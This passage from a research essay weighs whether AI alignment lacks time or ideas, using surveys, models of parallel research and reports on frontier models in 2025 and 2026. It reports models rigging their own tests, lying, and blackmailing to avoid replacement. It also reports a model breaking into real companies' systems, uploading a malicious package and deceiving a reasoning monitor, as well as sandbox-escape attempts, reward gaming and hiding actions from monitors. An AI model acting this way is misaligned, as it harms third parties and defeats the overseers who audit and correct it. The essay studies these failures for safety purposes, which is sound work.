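| Hubinger | Possibly as hard as Apollo | Methods for systems that people can't check, and time to study them | |
| Kidd | | Research leads and independent approaches | |
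| Soares and Yudkowsky | Beyond current concepts | The right concepts, and decades to find them | A worldwide halt |

Amodei, Greenblatt and Pachocki would all try to gain time through common limits on several developers, and nobody in the table proposes a single project for that purpose. The table isn't a representative sample, though, and Forethought's proposal for an international project includes a short monopoly.

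### What surveys have asked

No survey of alignment researchers between 2024 and 2026 appears to have asked directly whether the field lacks time or ideas. The closest is AE Studio's survey, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). About 125 alignment researchers answered, nearly all recruited through an online forum. Most were under 30, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

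Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They generally disagreed with the statement "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment" and doubted that current research covered the range of plausible approaches well. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. If a majority doubted the coverage, at least a tenth of respondents must have both doubted it and supported a pause or dramatic slowdown, so the people who want more time overlap with those who want more ideas.

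Respondents' preferences among research directions don't entirely fit with a wish for variety. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theory. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer work that gives visible results quickly. They acknowledge that their company pursues neglected approaches and so has an interest in that explanation. Respondents may instead have thought the neglected theories were poor.

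The *Expert Survey* (2025) took a narrower measure, asking researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security by importance and tractability. Its introduction describes a shortage of skilled researchers and great uncertainty about which directions would reduce the most risk for a given effort. The ratings can help a funder choose areas, but they can't show whether the field would gain more from another year or from another ten areas.

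The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. In February, their median estimate of "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The organisers also asked them to choose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. Advocacy and policy were among the leading choices.

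The respondents may still have thought alignment was hard, but believed that technical work already had more resources or that policy could win it more time. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards fewer. In essays written for the summit, attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going. One critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, and estimated that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

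Surveys of AI researchers outside alignment are larger but less specific. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked about Russell's argument that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, not what they want. 36% of respondents thought this problem was harder than other problems in AI, and 21% thought it was much harder. They did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today. Some may have expected better opportunities later, while others may have doubted that anyone could make progress, but we can't tell which from their answers.

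Some disagreement also comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes 111 AI experts who fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Hubinger's largest worry depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to seek things such as self-preservation whatever their goals are, but only 21% of the experts had heard of it.

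A forum poll from June 2026 shows how a survey can hide this division. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked whether robust alignment requires developers to intervene during pretraining. One reader replied that he expected no current approach to work, and that whatever did work would be completely different. Brazilek explained that people should disagree with the statement if they thought either that later training was enough or that the field needed a new paradigm.

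Optimists and deep pessimists would therefore have given the same answer. Asking whether alignment needs another year could have the same problem, since people who think the field will succeed anyway and people who think it needs decades might both say no.

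## What is known about adding people and approaches to a hard problem

Surveys are unlikely to settle how far more people or more ideas can make up for a shortage of time. Other fields have faced this trade-off for longer. Engineers have worked out how much faster a job goes when more workers share it, and economists have studied when it is worth funding several designs for the same aircraft. Little of this work concerns AI, but it helps quantify the disagreement.

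### Adding people

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. Suppose a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, and n workers split the rest evenly. Engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster the job then goes:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a fifth of a research problem is sequential, ten people solve it about 3.6 times as fast as one person, and a hundred people solve it about 4.8 times as fast. Adding more people can never make the work more than 5 times as fast, because the sequential fifth still takes the same amount of time.

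Much of the disagreement about alignment is about the size of s, the share of the work that is sequential. If s is 5%, ten people make the work 6.9 times faster, and the limit is 20 times however many people are added. If s is 50%, those figures are 1.8 and 2. Nobody has measured s for alignment, and it can change. For example, Anthropic's team shortened the sequential part by using quicker trials when correcting the blackmail fault.

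Amdahl's formula also assumes that shared work stops while the sequential part is under way. If the two can overlap, as in Soares's model, a field needs fewer people to reach the maximum speedup, but the maximum is the same.

Amdahl's law overstates the benefit of large teams because it counts every extra person as fully useful. In practice, researchers often repeat one another's work. Growth economists allow for this by making research output proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ is the duplication exponent. Doubling the number of researchers doubles output if λ is 1 but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

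Most published estimates of how research output grows with spending are based on patents. In 1993 the economist Samuel Kortum reported estimates of about 0.1 to 0.6 for the exponent that links patents to research spending. Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and Frank Windmeijer found a value of about 0.5 for American firms in 2002. These figures are a rough guide at best, because patents miss much of what research produces, and a study of single firms can miss both the work that rivals duplicate and the ideas that firms pick up from each other. The exponent for a whole field could therefore be higher or lower.

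The table shows how much faster a field would work with more people if a fifth of its work were sequential, if duplication had an exponent of 0.5, and if both were true.

| People | A fifth of the work sequential | Duplication exponent of 0.5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 32 | 4.4 |
| Unlimited | 5 | No limit | 5 |

When researchers duplicate each other's work, a hundred people achieve what ten would achieve without duplication. Duplication alone doesn't limit how much a field can achieve, so enough extra researchers can make up for it. But each further gain takes many more people, and few fields can find a hundred times as many good researchers.

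Some duplication happens because people don't know what others are trying. F. M. Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) compares choosing research projects to throwing darts at a board with 100 cells, each with a different payoff. A second dart in the same cell adds no payoff. When Scherer simulated 100 random throws, about 36 on average landed in a cell that had already been hit. Researchers who know which projects others have chosen can choose different ones, so better communication can reduce this waste.

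Diminishing returns are also a reason to spread people out. Suppose 500 people work on one line of alignment research and ten on another, and the exponent is 0.5 within each. Moving ten people from the large group to the small one would cut the large group's output by about 1% and raise the small group's by 41%. If the two lines are about equally promising, those ten people would add far more in the smaller one. They would need someone able to lead them, though, and Kidd considers such leaders the main shortage.

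In a 1962 book on weapons development, Merton Peck and Scherer also listed two ways to save time besides adding talent. Developers can overlap steps, starting the next one before the last has yielded all its useful information. An AI company does this if it begins training a new model before it has finished auditing the old one. This saves time, but the new model may repeat a fault that the audit would have found. Developers can also pursue several approaches at once, so that at least one succeeds as early as possible.

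### Racing several approaches

Suppose an approach to a problem will certainly work in the end, but is equally likely to take any time between 10 and 30 years. On average it takes 20. If n teams pursue independent approaches like this one, the expected time until the first succeeds is

10 + 20/(n + 1) years

The finishing times of n approaches divide the 20 years of uncertainty into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the earliest approach finishes, on average, 20/(n + 1) years after year 10. The expected time is 14 years with four approaches and 12 years with nine. It can't fall below 10 years, because no approach can finish sooner.

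Adding approaches saves time, even when nobody divides up the work, because one of them is likely to succeed early by luck. The saving shrinks quickly, from more than three years for the second approach to about two months for the tenth.

Adding approaches also saves less time if they share a cause of delay. They might all have to wait for the same tool for looking inside models, or for models capable enough to study. Suppose up to 10 of the 20 uncertain years come from a shared delay and up to 10 from each approach's own difficulties, with every length of each delay equally likely. A single approach still takes 20 years on average, but adding others saves only half as much time.

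| Independent teams | Expected years, separate delays | Expected years, half the delay shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 |
| 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 15 |

If dangerous AI arrives in 15 years, a single approach has a 25% chance of finishing before then. Five more years would raise that to 50%, but three more independent approaches would raise it to 68%, so in this case the extra approaches help more than the extra years. If dangerous AI arrives in nine years, only more time would help, however many approaches there are.

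When the time available is close to the minimum needed, time and variety make each other more valuable. With 11 years, one approach has a 5% chance of success. With four approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. Two more years add 10 percentage points to the chance with one approach, but 29 points with four. People who want a slowdown have a reason to support unusual lines of research, because a field with more of them would gain more from the extra time.

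How much variety helps alignment depends on the shortest time in which a workable method could be found. Someone who thinks one could come within a year or two can expect a lot from variety. In Soares's account, the longest pieces of the work take 25 years, so he would expect very little from variety unless someone found an approach that avoided those pieces.

### Exploring several designs, then choosing

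Teams can start several approaches and drop some before finishing them. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, RAND Corporation economist Richard Nelson (1959) studied whether developers should build several early versions and then continue with the best. He concluded that this is most clearly worthwhile when developers seek a large technical advance, are very unsure which option is best, and can build prototypes that are cheap compared with the whole system.

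In a 1961 paper he illustrated the idea with a fighter aircraft, and Scherer retells the example. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is a poor design, which will still work but needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force tests all the prototypes at the same time and continues with a good one if there is one.

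| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 |
| Up to 3, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Prototypes beyond the second save more time but raise the total cost. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost the Air Force $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice. At $10 million a month, the best number would be six.

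Scherer added the last row of the table, in which the Air Force builds one prototype and builds another only if the first turns out to be poor. This would be the cheapest option but also the slowest, taking 19 months longer on average than building three prototypes at once. So a field should try approaches one after another if it is short of money or people, and together if it is short of time.

Working in sequence has an advantage when a failed attempt shows people how to improve the next one, while working in parallel has an advantage when teams can learn from each other. Both happen in alignment research. Anthropic's researchers built a successful training set after seeing why an earlier one fell short, and a test that one company develops can help all the others at once.

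The atomic bomb project shows why it can be risky to choose early. In May 1942, American officials were supporting five ways of producing the material for a bomb, and expected each to cost about $100 million. They took four of them as far as production. According to Scherer, opinion about which was most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, separating uranium in centrifuges was one of the two favourites, but it proved too difficult and officials cancelled its plant within a year. If they had funded only centrifuges, they would have lost that year. Poorer countries later came to prefer centrifuges, so the idea was good, but people could not make it work soon enough.

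Most research fields can combine working in parallel with working in sequence. Scherer calculated the most profitable plans when each attempt takes a year and has a 1% chance of success, roughly like an early search for a new drug. For a discovery worth $25,000 a year, with attempts costing $1,000 each, the best one-round plan was 108 attempts, with a 66% chance of at least one success. With two rounds, the best plan was up to 174 attempts, stopping if the first round succeeded, and the chance of success rose to 83%. With four rounds, it was 93%.

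The second round raised the profit a great deal, but the third and fourth added little. If this pattern holds for alignment, a developer with time for two rounds of work on its strongest model is in a much better position than one with time for only one. A lead of a few months, as in Greenblatt's Plan C, might provide time for the second round. However, Scherer assumed in this calculation that people learn nothing from failed attempts. Alignment researchers do learn from them, so further rounds should be worth more to them than to the drug developers he modeled.

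### When a community settles too early

Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, describe continuing with two or more approaches until developers have learned enough for a manager to make a clear choice. No manager makes that choice for a whole scientific field. Researchers decide for themselves what to work on, and they can all abandon a promising approach at about the same time.

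In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old, well-understood one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment that seems better to them, so two of them test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both happen to get slightly discouraging results.

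If all four see both results, their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. None of them thinks the new treatment is better, so none of them tests it again, and work on the old treatment can't reveal the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 56%, and she would have run another test that might have revealed the mistake. In this example, there is a 16% chance that both tests mislead the researchers in this way.

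Zollman modeled larger groups with a bandit problem, named after a slang term for a slot machine. In each round, each researcher chooses one of two machines. One pays out at a known rate. The other's rate is unknown and may be better or worse, and researchers can learn about it only if someone plays that machine. They see the results of the people they are connected to, revise their beliefs and choose again.

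He ran 10,000 simulations for each of several patterns of connection. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results found the better machine fastest, but they were also the most likely to abandon it. Groups arranged in a ring, in which each person saw only two neighbours' results, were the most reliable and the slowest. In a ring, a run of bad luck discourages a few people, while the others carry on and may later persuade them to return.

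Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that a group could keep testing a second option without limiting communication if its members began with extreme beliefs, which take a lot of evidence to change. Groups with both extreme beliefs and limited communication never agreed on the better option. He concluded that a field needs transient diversity, meaning variety that lasts long enough for people to find out which approach is best and then ends.

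This could be an argument for keeping alignment teams apart, but the result depends heavily on the simulation's settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. In his version, the known option worked 50% of the time and the better one 50.1% of the time. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was below 2% when the better option worked 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%.

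The ring also lost most of its advantage in larger groups. When 100 researchers shared all their results, they found the better option in about 99% of simulations, after an average of 20 rounds. In a ring they always found it but needed 1,977 rounds, so the ring would make sense only for a field with a great deal of time.

Sharing fewer results helped only when the group was small, each batch of data was small, and the two options were nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues also note that it is odd to share less data when data are scarce. They suggest better ways to avoid settling too early, which would preserve variety without hiding anyone's results. Some researchers could keep exploring approaches that look less promising, or a field could agree on how much evidence it needs before it drops a theory.

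Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, comes to a similar view after reviewing the later models and experiments. Spreading people among different options helps when a problem is hard, and matters little when it is easy. In experiments, limiting what volunteers see sometimes leads them to explore more widely and do better as a group. But methods of preserving variety usually delay agreement, and some can divide a community into camps. Wu and O’Connor (2023), in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, warn that such methods can do harm by keeping scientists from agreeing quickly on a successful theory.

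Researchers also tend to explore too little when they act alone, because whoever tries an unlikely approach bears the loss if it fails, while everyone benefits if it succeeds. A funder can correct this by paying for approaches few would choose for themselves. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has suggested that the credit scientists get for being first already partly corrects it, because a neglected approach offers a better chance of a large reward.

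### More rivals in software contests

Simulation results depend on how the simulations are set up, so a large study of real competitions is a useful check. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examined 9,661 contests on 645 problems at TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. Contestants had 75 minutes to write programs for three problems, in virtual rooms of at most 20 people, and a large set of automatic tests scored the programs. Rooms of different sizes worked on the same problems, so the researchers could see the effect of adding competitors.

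Economists had often advised contest organisers to admit few competitors, and some models put the ideal number at two. With more rivals, each person is less likely to win and so has less reason to try hard. Boudreau and colleagues found that results worsened across the whole range of contestants as more people competed. But the best result held up better than the others, since each additional person was another chance at an exceptional solution. The reduced effort and the added chances had effects of similar size.

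The net effect of adding rivals depended on how uncertain the problem was. The researchers treated a problem as more uncertain if it drew on more areas of knowledge. For example, finding the most popular person in a social network might need both the mathematics of networks and methods for processing text. Problems in a single area usually have a standard solution, and on these the loss of effort outweighed the extra chances of a good solution. On highly uncertain problems, more rivals improved the best result and discouraged people less.

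Alignment draws on computer science, philosophy, psychology and security, and nobody knows which approach will work, which supports the case for variety. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study of scientific contests in which people were more likely to solve a problem the further it lay from their own field. That is a reason to bring in outsiders, who are less likely to share the assumptions of people trained by the same few mentors.

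It is harder to say how well the loss of effort carries over to alignment research. The contests offered cash and public rankings that depended on beating the others in the room. Alignment researchers also compete for jobs, grants and credit, but they gain if someone else succeeds, because everyone is safer. The contests also lasted little more than an hour, so they can't show how people behave over years of work with uncertain funding.

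### Where alignment fits these models

Scherer found that developers should try more approaches when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to succeed. Alignment meets both conditions, at least for people who think existing methods will probably fail. Some of its prototypes are also cheap, since a small team can train a model organism or test an idea on a small open model for far less than a frontier model costs.

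Other approaches don't have a cheap early stage. Developing Scientist AI, for example, would mean building a different kind of AI system. For some faults, the only informative prototype may be a frontier model. In those cases, Nelson's condition fails because the prototype costs nearly as much as the finished system.

Alignment may also need several successes. In Nelson's example the Air Force wants one good aircraft, but an AI developer may need a training method, a reliable test for scheming and a way of supervising work that people can't judge. Suppose it needs four such parts, and each takes between 10 and 30 years, as in the earlier calculation. With one team on each part, the slowest team determines the date, and the expected time is 26 years. With two independent teams on each part it falls to about 22 years, and with three to about 19. Variety still helps, but it takes twelve teams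 to beat the 20 years expected from one team if only one part were needed.

An alignment method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next, whereas an aircraft design that passes its tests will still fly in ten years. So even after the field finds the best method for today's models, it shouldn't abandon all the others. A few people may need to keep the alternatives ready, which would make the diversity more lasting than the transient kind Zollman describes.

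The largest difference is feedback. TopCoder knew within 15 minutes whose program was best, and the Air Force could fly its prototypes. Alignment researchers can measure how a model behaves in a test, but they can't yet measure how a much more capable model will behave when nobody can check it.

Suppose that in Nelson's example, the test flights make 20% of good designs look poor and 20% of poor designs look good. Five prototypes then take an expected 49 months, only slightly better than two prototypes with perfect tests. However many prototypes the Air Force builds, the design it chooses has at most a 73% chance of being good, and the expected time can't fall below 48 months. If both error rates are 10%, four prototypes take an expected 47 months, which is less than any number of prototypes would take with the less accurate tests.

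Zollman's model is too optimistic if the errors have a common cause, because it treats misleading results as bad luck that further trials will eventually correct. An AI that hides its aims can pass the same test every time, so more trials would make researchers more confident in the wrong method, whether or not they shared their results. They would need a different kind of test, which is why the bumpers plan includes half a dozen largely independent ones.

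Conceptual work has even less feedback, because no experiment can settle it. Researchers may then judge an approach partly by who else has taken it up. Economists call the result an information cascade, which Zollman explains with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns privately drawing three marbles and announcing which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose three people have announced red, and you then draw two blue and one red. The first person must have drawn more red than blue, so your draw can at best cancel out that first draw, and you sensibly announce red as well. Everyone after you does the same, even if most marbles in the bag are blue.

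Laboratory experiments have largely confirmed that groups waste information in this way. People sometimes ignore the others and trust their own draw, which helps the group by giving those after them new information. In alignment, a respected researcher's move to a new agenda is like an announcement, and a young researcher may follow without knowing how strong the reasons for it were.

The remedy is to share more evidence, which is almost the opposite of keeping teams apart. The people with the marbles go wrong because they see each other's conclusions but not the draws behind them. If they showed their marbles, they could count them. Alignment researchers can do something similar by publishing failed experiments and explaining why they left one approach for another.

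## What progress on frontier models in 2025 and 2026 shows

Frontier developers published much about their models' behaviour in 2025 and 2026, including some of the failures. The most hopeful account comes from Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic and so is partly judging his own employer's models. Early in 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo, because companies had begun to use much more reinforcement learning and the resulting models behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often rigged the tests of its own code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike wrote that the memo had aged badly.

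### Six months of measured improvement

Leike's main evidence is automated auditing. Researchers give an AI model, the auditor, a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a shutdown that the model being tested can prevent only by harming people. The auditor then tries to get the tested model to misbehave, and a third model reads the record and judges the tested model's conduct. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best measure available.

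By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Claude Opus 4, released that May. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over this period, and Leike rates OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as equal to Opus 4.5.

A model might score well because it recognises that it is being tested, so Anthropic looked for signs of this inside its models. While training Opus 4.5, researchers found a set of data that made the model much more likely to notice tests. They removed the data, and the final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. If test awareness had produced most of the good scores, removing its source should have made the scores worse. Leike concludes that test awareness played a minor part, though he can't say whether the same is true of other companies' models.

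He draws his main lesson from the blackmail problem. Opus 4 had blackmailed people in up to 96% of trials in some versions of the test. Anthropic added example conversations, new reinforcement learning tasks and artificial data for the system that scores answers, and the rate fell to about zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Kutasov and colleagues found that even trivial changes to ordinary chat exercises helped. They added varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools the model never needed. Models trained on the mixture improved faster on the blackmail test and two similar ones.

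Nobody could have predicted that from theory, but researchers could discover it with little compute by experimenting on small models. They also tested on small models whether good conduct would survive further reinforcement learning, and the models that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. This is the best evidence so far that quick iteration works. It all comes from one company, though, and in his account Leike credits Jon Kutasov with most of the work, so the two reports are not independent.

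Anthropic also made these gains without slowing down, releasing several new models during the same six months. The progress of 2025 therefore shows that researchers can do useful alignment work at that pace, but not how much more they would have done with another six months.

### Tasks that nobody can grade

Leike also reports that Anthropic's team spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", such as judging whether a research idea is promising, and made little headway. There is no agreed way to grade the results of these tasks.

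The team works on methods that let people supervise models more capable than themselves, and it has a good way to measure how well these methods work when the tasks have known answers. For example, a weak supervisor might get 60% of questions right, while a strong model trained on the correct answers gets 90%. If the strong model gets 81% when trained only on the weak supervisor's answers, the method has recovered 21 of the 30 points between them, or 70% of the performance gap. Researchers can then try many methods and keep those that recover the most. For a fuzzy task, they can't measure the equivalent of the 90%, because nobody has the correct answers to train on or to mark against.

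Leike admits that the team doesn't really know why it made so little progress. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which people have supplied judgements don't reward careful reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning can't help with them. The methods might work on better-chosen fuzzy tasks, or they might fail on all of them. A second team that started from different tasks might find out which, so this failure gives some support to the case for more independent approaches. It gives less support to the case for more time alone, since one able team spent a large part of a year on the problem and still doesn't know what went wrong.

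Leike still thinks many parts of alignment research are measurable, and he expects AI systems to take over much of the work. But on this reading of 2025, iteration worked on faults that an auditor could provoke and a judge could recognise, and it stalled where researchers had no score to improve.

### Whether iteration hides faults

A rising audit score could also mean that developers have become good at producing models that pass audits. Redwood Research has argued this in terms of drift. When a developer repeatedly tests and retrains a model, retraining corrects the faults the tests can detect, but other faults can accumulate from one round to the next.

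A small calculation shows how this can happen while the model gets safer on average. Suppose a training attempt has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model, a 45% chance of producing one with a fault the tests always catch, and a 5% chance of producing one with a fault they never catch. If the developer retrains until a model passes, the chance that the final model is misaligned falls from 50% to about 9%. But any fault in that model is one the tests never catch, and the chance of such a fault has risen from 5% to about 9%.

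Suppose also that hidden faults carry over to later models, perhaps because each model helps write the training data for the next. If each generation has a 9% chance of acquiring such a fault, the chance of having one after eight generations is about 53%, and every audit would have come out clean. If hidden faults don't carry over, the chance stays at 9%. Much of the argument therefore depends on how readily faults pass from one model to the next, which nobody has measured well.

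Developers can reduce drift by keeping some tests out of the cycle, as Larsen and Greenblatt advise. Anthropic's search for test awareness inside Opus 4.5 was partly such a check, but Anthropic then used the result to change the training.

The audits faced a harder test in 2026, when Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes four such incidents. It found three in a scan of about 141,000 records and the fourth among records that the scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did because an outside partner had set up the exercises incorrectly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems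 installed it, and the model used passwords leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Researchers reran it from points in the record, editing what it saw to make clear that the internet was probably real. It admitted more readily that it might cause harm, but it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue its task. The company acknowledges that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

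That is a serious failure of auditing, though not necessarily the one that the drift argument predicts, because the right test could detect the fault. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When researchers built one, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of trials, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found examples of this biased reasoning in its training records, but they didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding them.

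Other findings fit the drift argument better. When Anthropic tried a monitor that reads models' reasoning on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor concluded from the reasoning that the systems were simulated and raised no alarm. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. If a model's account of itself depends on the audience, researchers will have trouble finding its faults by questioning it.

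The newer models' 30% is also hard to interpret. They took harmful actions only after stating that the exercise was simulated, which was true this time, so Anthropic doubts how far the result applies to the real world. Kutasov and colleagues had already warned in May that the company's auditing couldn't rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action by itself.

### Better models and higher stakes

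Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks models are becoming better aligned but not fast enough. He set out this view in March 2026 in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. He calls the graphs fake because he drew them from intuition, not data. One shows AI abilities rising exponentially. Another shows alignment improving with ability, but the standard that society needs rising faster because people give more capable models more important work.

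If a new model fails a third as often as the old one, but each failure does ten times as much harm, the expected harm is more than three times as great. The record of 2025 and 2026 looks somewhat like this. In 2025, a Claude model blackmailed a fictional supervisor in a test. A year later, models that scored far better on that test attacked real companies.

New abilities can also expose faults that earlier models had no chance to show. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its previous models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, the sealed computing environment in which developers run them. A newer model, trained to work towards a goal for much longer, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Auditors could learn little about this behaviour from the older models, because those models gave up too soon.

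Barak wants methods that use more computing power to improve honesty, monitoring and attention to what people intend. He expects these to come from many rounds of experiment rather than one clever idea. This puts him with those who favour iteration, but his approach still requires new methods. Nobody yet knows how to use more computing power effectively on the fuzzy tasks that Leike's team failed at.

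He also does not see a pause as the way to get those rounds of experiment. He thinks society's lack of preparation is perhaps the best argument for a pause, but he considers one infeasible and doubts that governments would use the time well.

Barak's main reason for hope is that models show little sign of scheming or colluding with one another, so developers can use some models to supervise others. He says that if models became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. Critics answered that developers remove the misalignment they can see, so their models will look aligned whether or not they are. In reply, Barak drew more graphs, including some in which models have hidden goals or develop them later. He thinks observed and actual alignment differ by a limited amount, but agrees that people must keep checking.

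### What the pauses bought

Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped or reversed parts of their training in 2026, which gives some evidence of how useful a few extra weeks are. Several of the stops involved training environments, the practice tasks in which a model learns by reinforcement. The last column of the table shows how each company says it used the time.

| Developer and time | What it stopped or undid | Length | What it did |
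|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Undid recent training of Claude Mythos Preview | Three days of training | Changed the tasks that had taught the model to game its rewards |
| Anthropic, April | Froze changes to its training environments | About a month | Rebuilt the system and repaired faulty environments |
| Anthropic, summer | Paused higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Built a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen |
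| OpenAI, summer | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Tightened isolation, extended monitoring and strengthened alignment training |
| OpenAI, September | Paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Had AI agents attack its own defences and repaired what they found |

Much of this time went into containment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes separating risky work from the internet and extending monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are supposed to stop an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic said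 it needed its summer pauses to introduce live monitoring and harden its sandboxes. These measures can keep a misaligned model from doing damage, but they don't change what it tries to do.

They also take a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, which gives a rough figure for one part of the safety tax. OpenAI's pause also delayed alignment research, since much of that research uses the same models and computers. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the secured systems first.

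After the summer's repairs, OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, but about three weeks later a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped again, and this time it used a great deal of computing power to run teams of AI agents that tried to break out. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI had left a few connections open for purposes such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that used them.

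OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" for its models to train in. The company said it chose this because of the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Keeping models offline reduces the danger during training but postpones the question of alignment, because customers will want the finished model to work online.

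The search for weaknesses probably depended more on labour than on calendar time. Many agents can attack many systems at once, and in September they found in days weaknesses that engineers had missed over the summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found another weakness, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

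### Time that went into alignment

Anthropic's freeze in April is better evidence about alignment itself. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating, and some were impossible to complete without it. Through a separate error, Anthropic had also trained some models on their written reasoning, a practice that both it and OpenAI try to avoid. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and readmitted them only after repair.

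To see how much such faults matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems, interfered with its own reward system and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several models that Anthropic had released behaved nearly as badly.

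The experiment shows that training in bad environments can make a model behave dangerously. It doesn't measure how much the April freeze helped, because the test model was trained on a high concentration of the worst tasks, whereas ordinary models encountered them among many sound ones. Some faulty environments got through even after the freeze, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, and that lapses in quality control contributed to the ones that happened.

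It is hard to say whether Anthropic lacked time or labour here. People had to judge each flagged environment, and more reviewers could have shared that work. But rebuilding the system while other teams kept changing it would have been much harder, and adding reviewers would not have made it easier. Around the same time, Anthropic also reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped work on most new product features. By early summer, most of the teams had met the targets it set for them.

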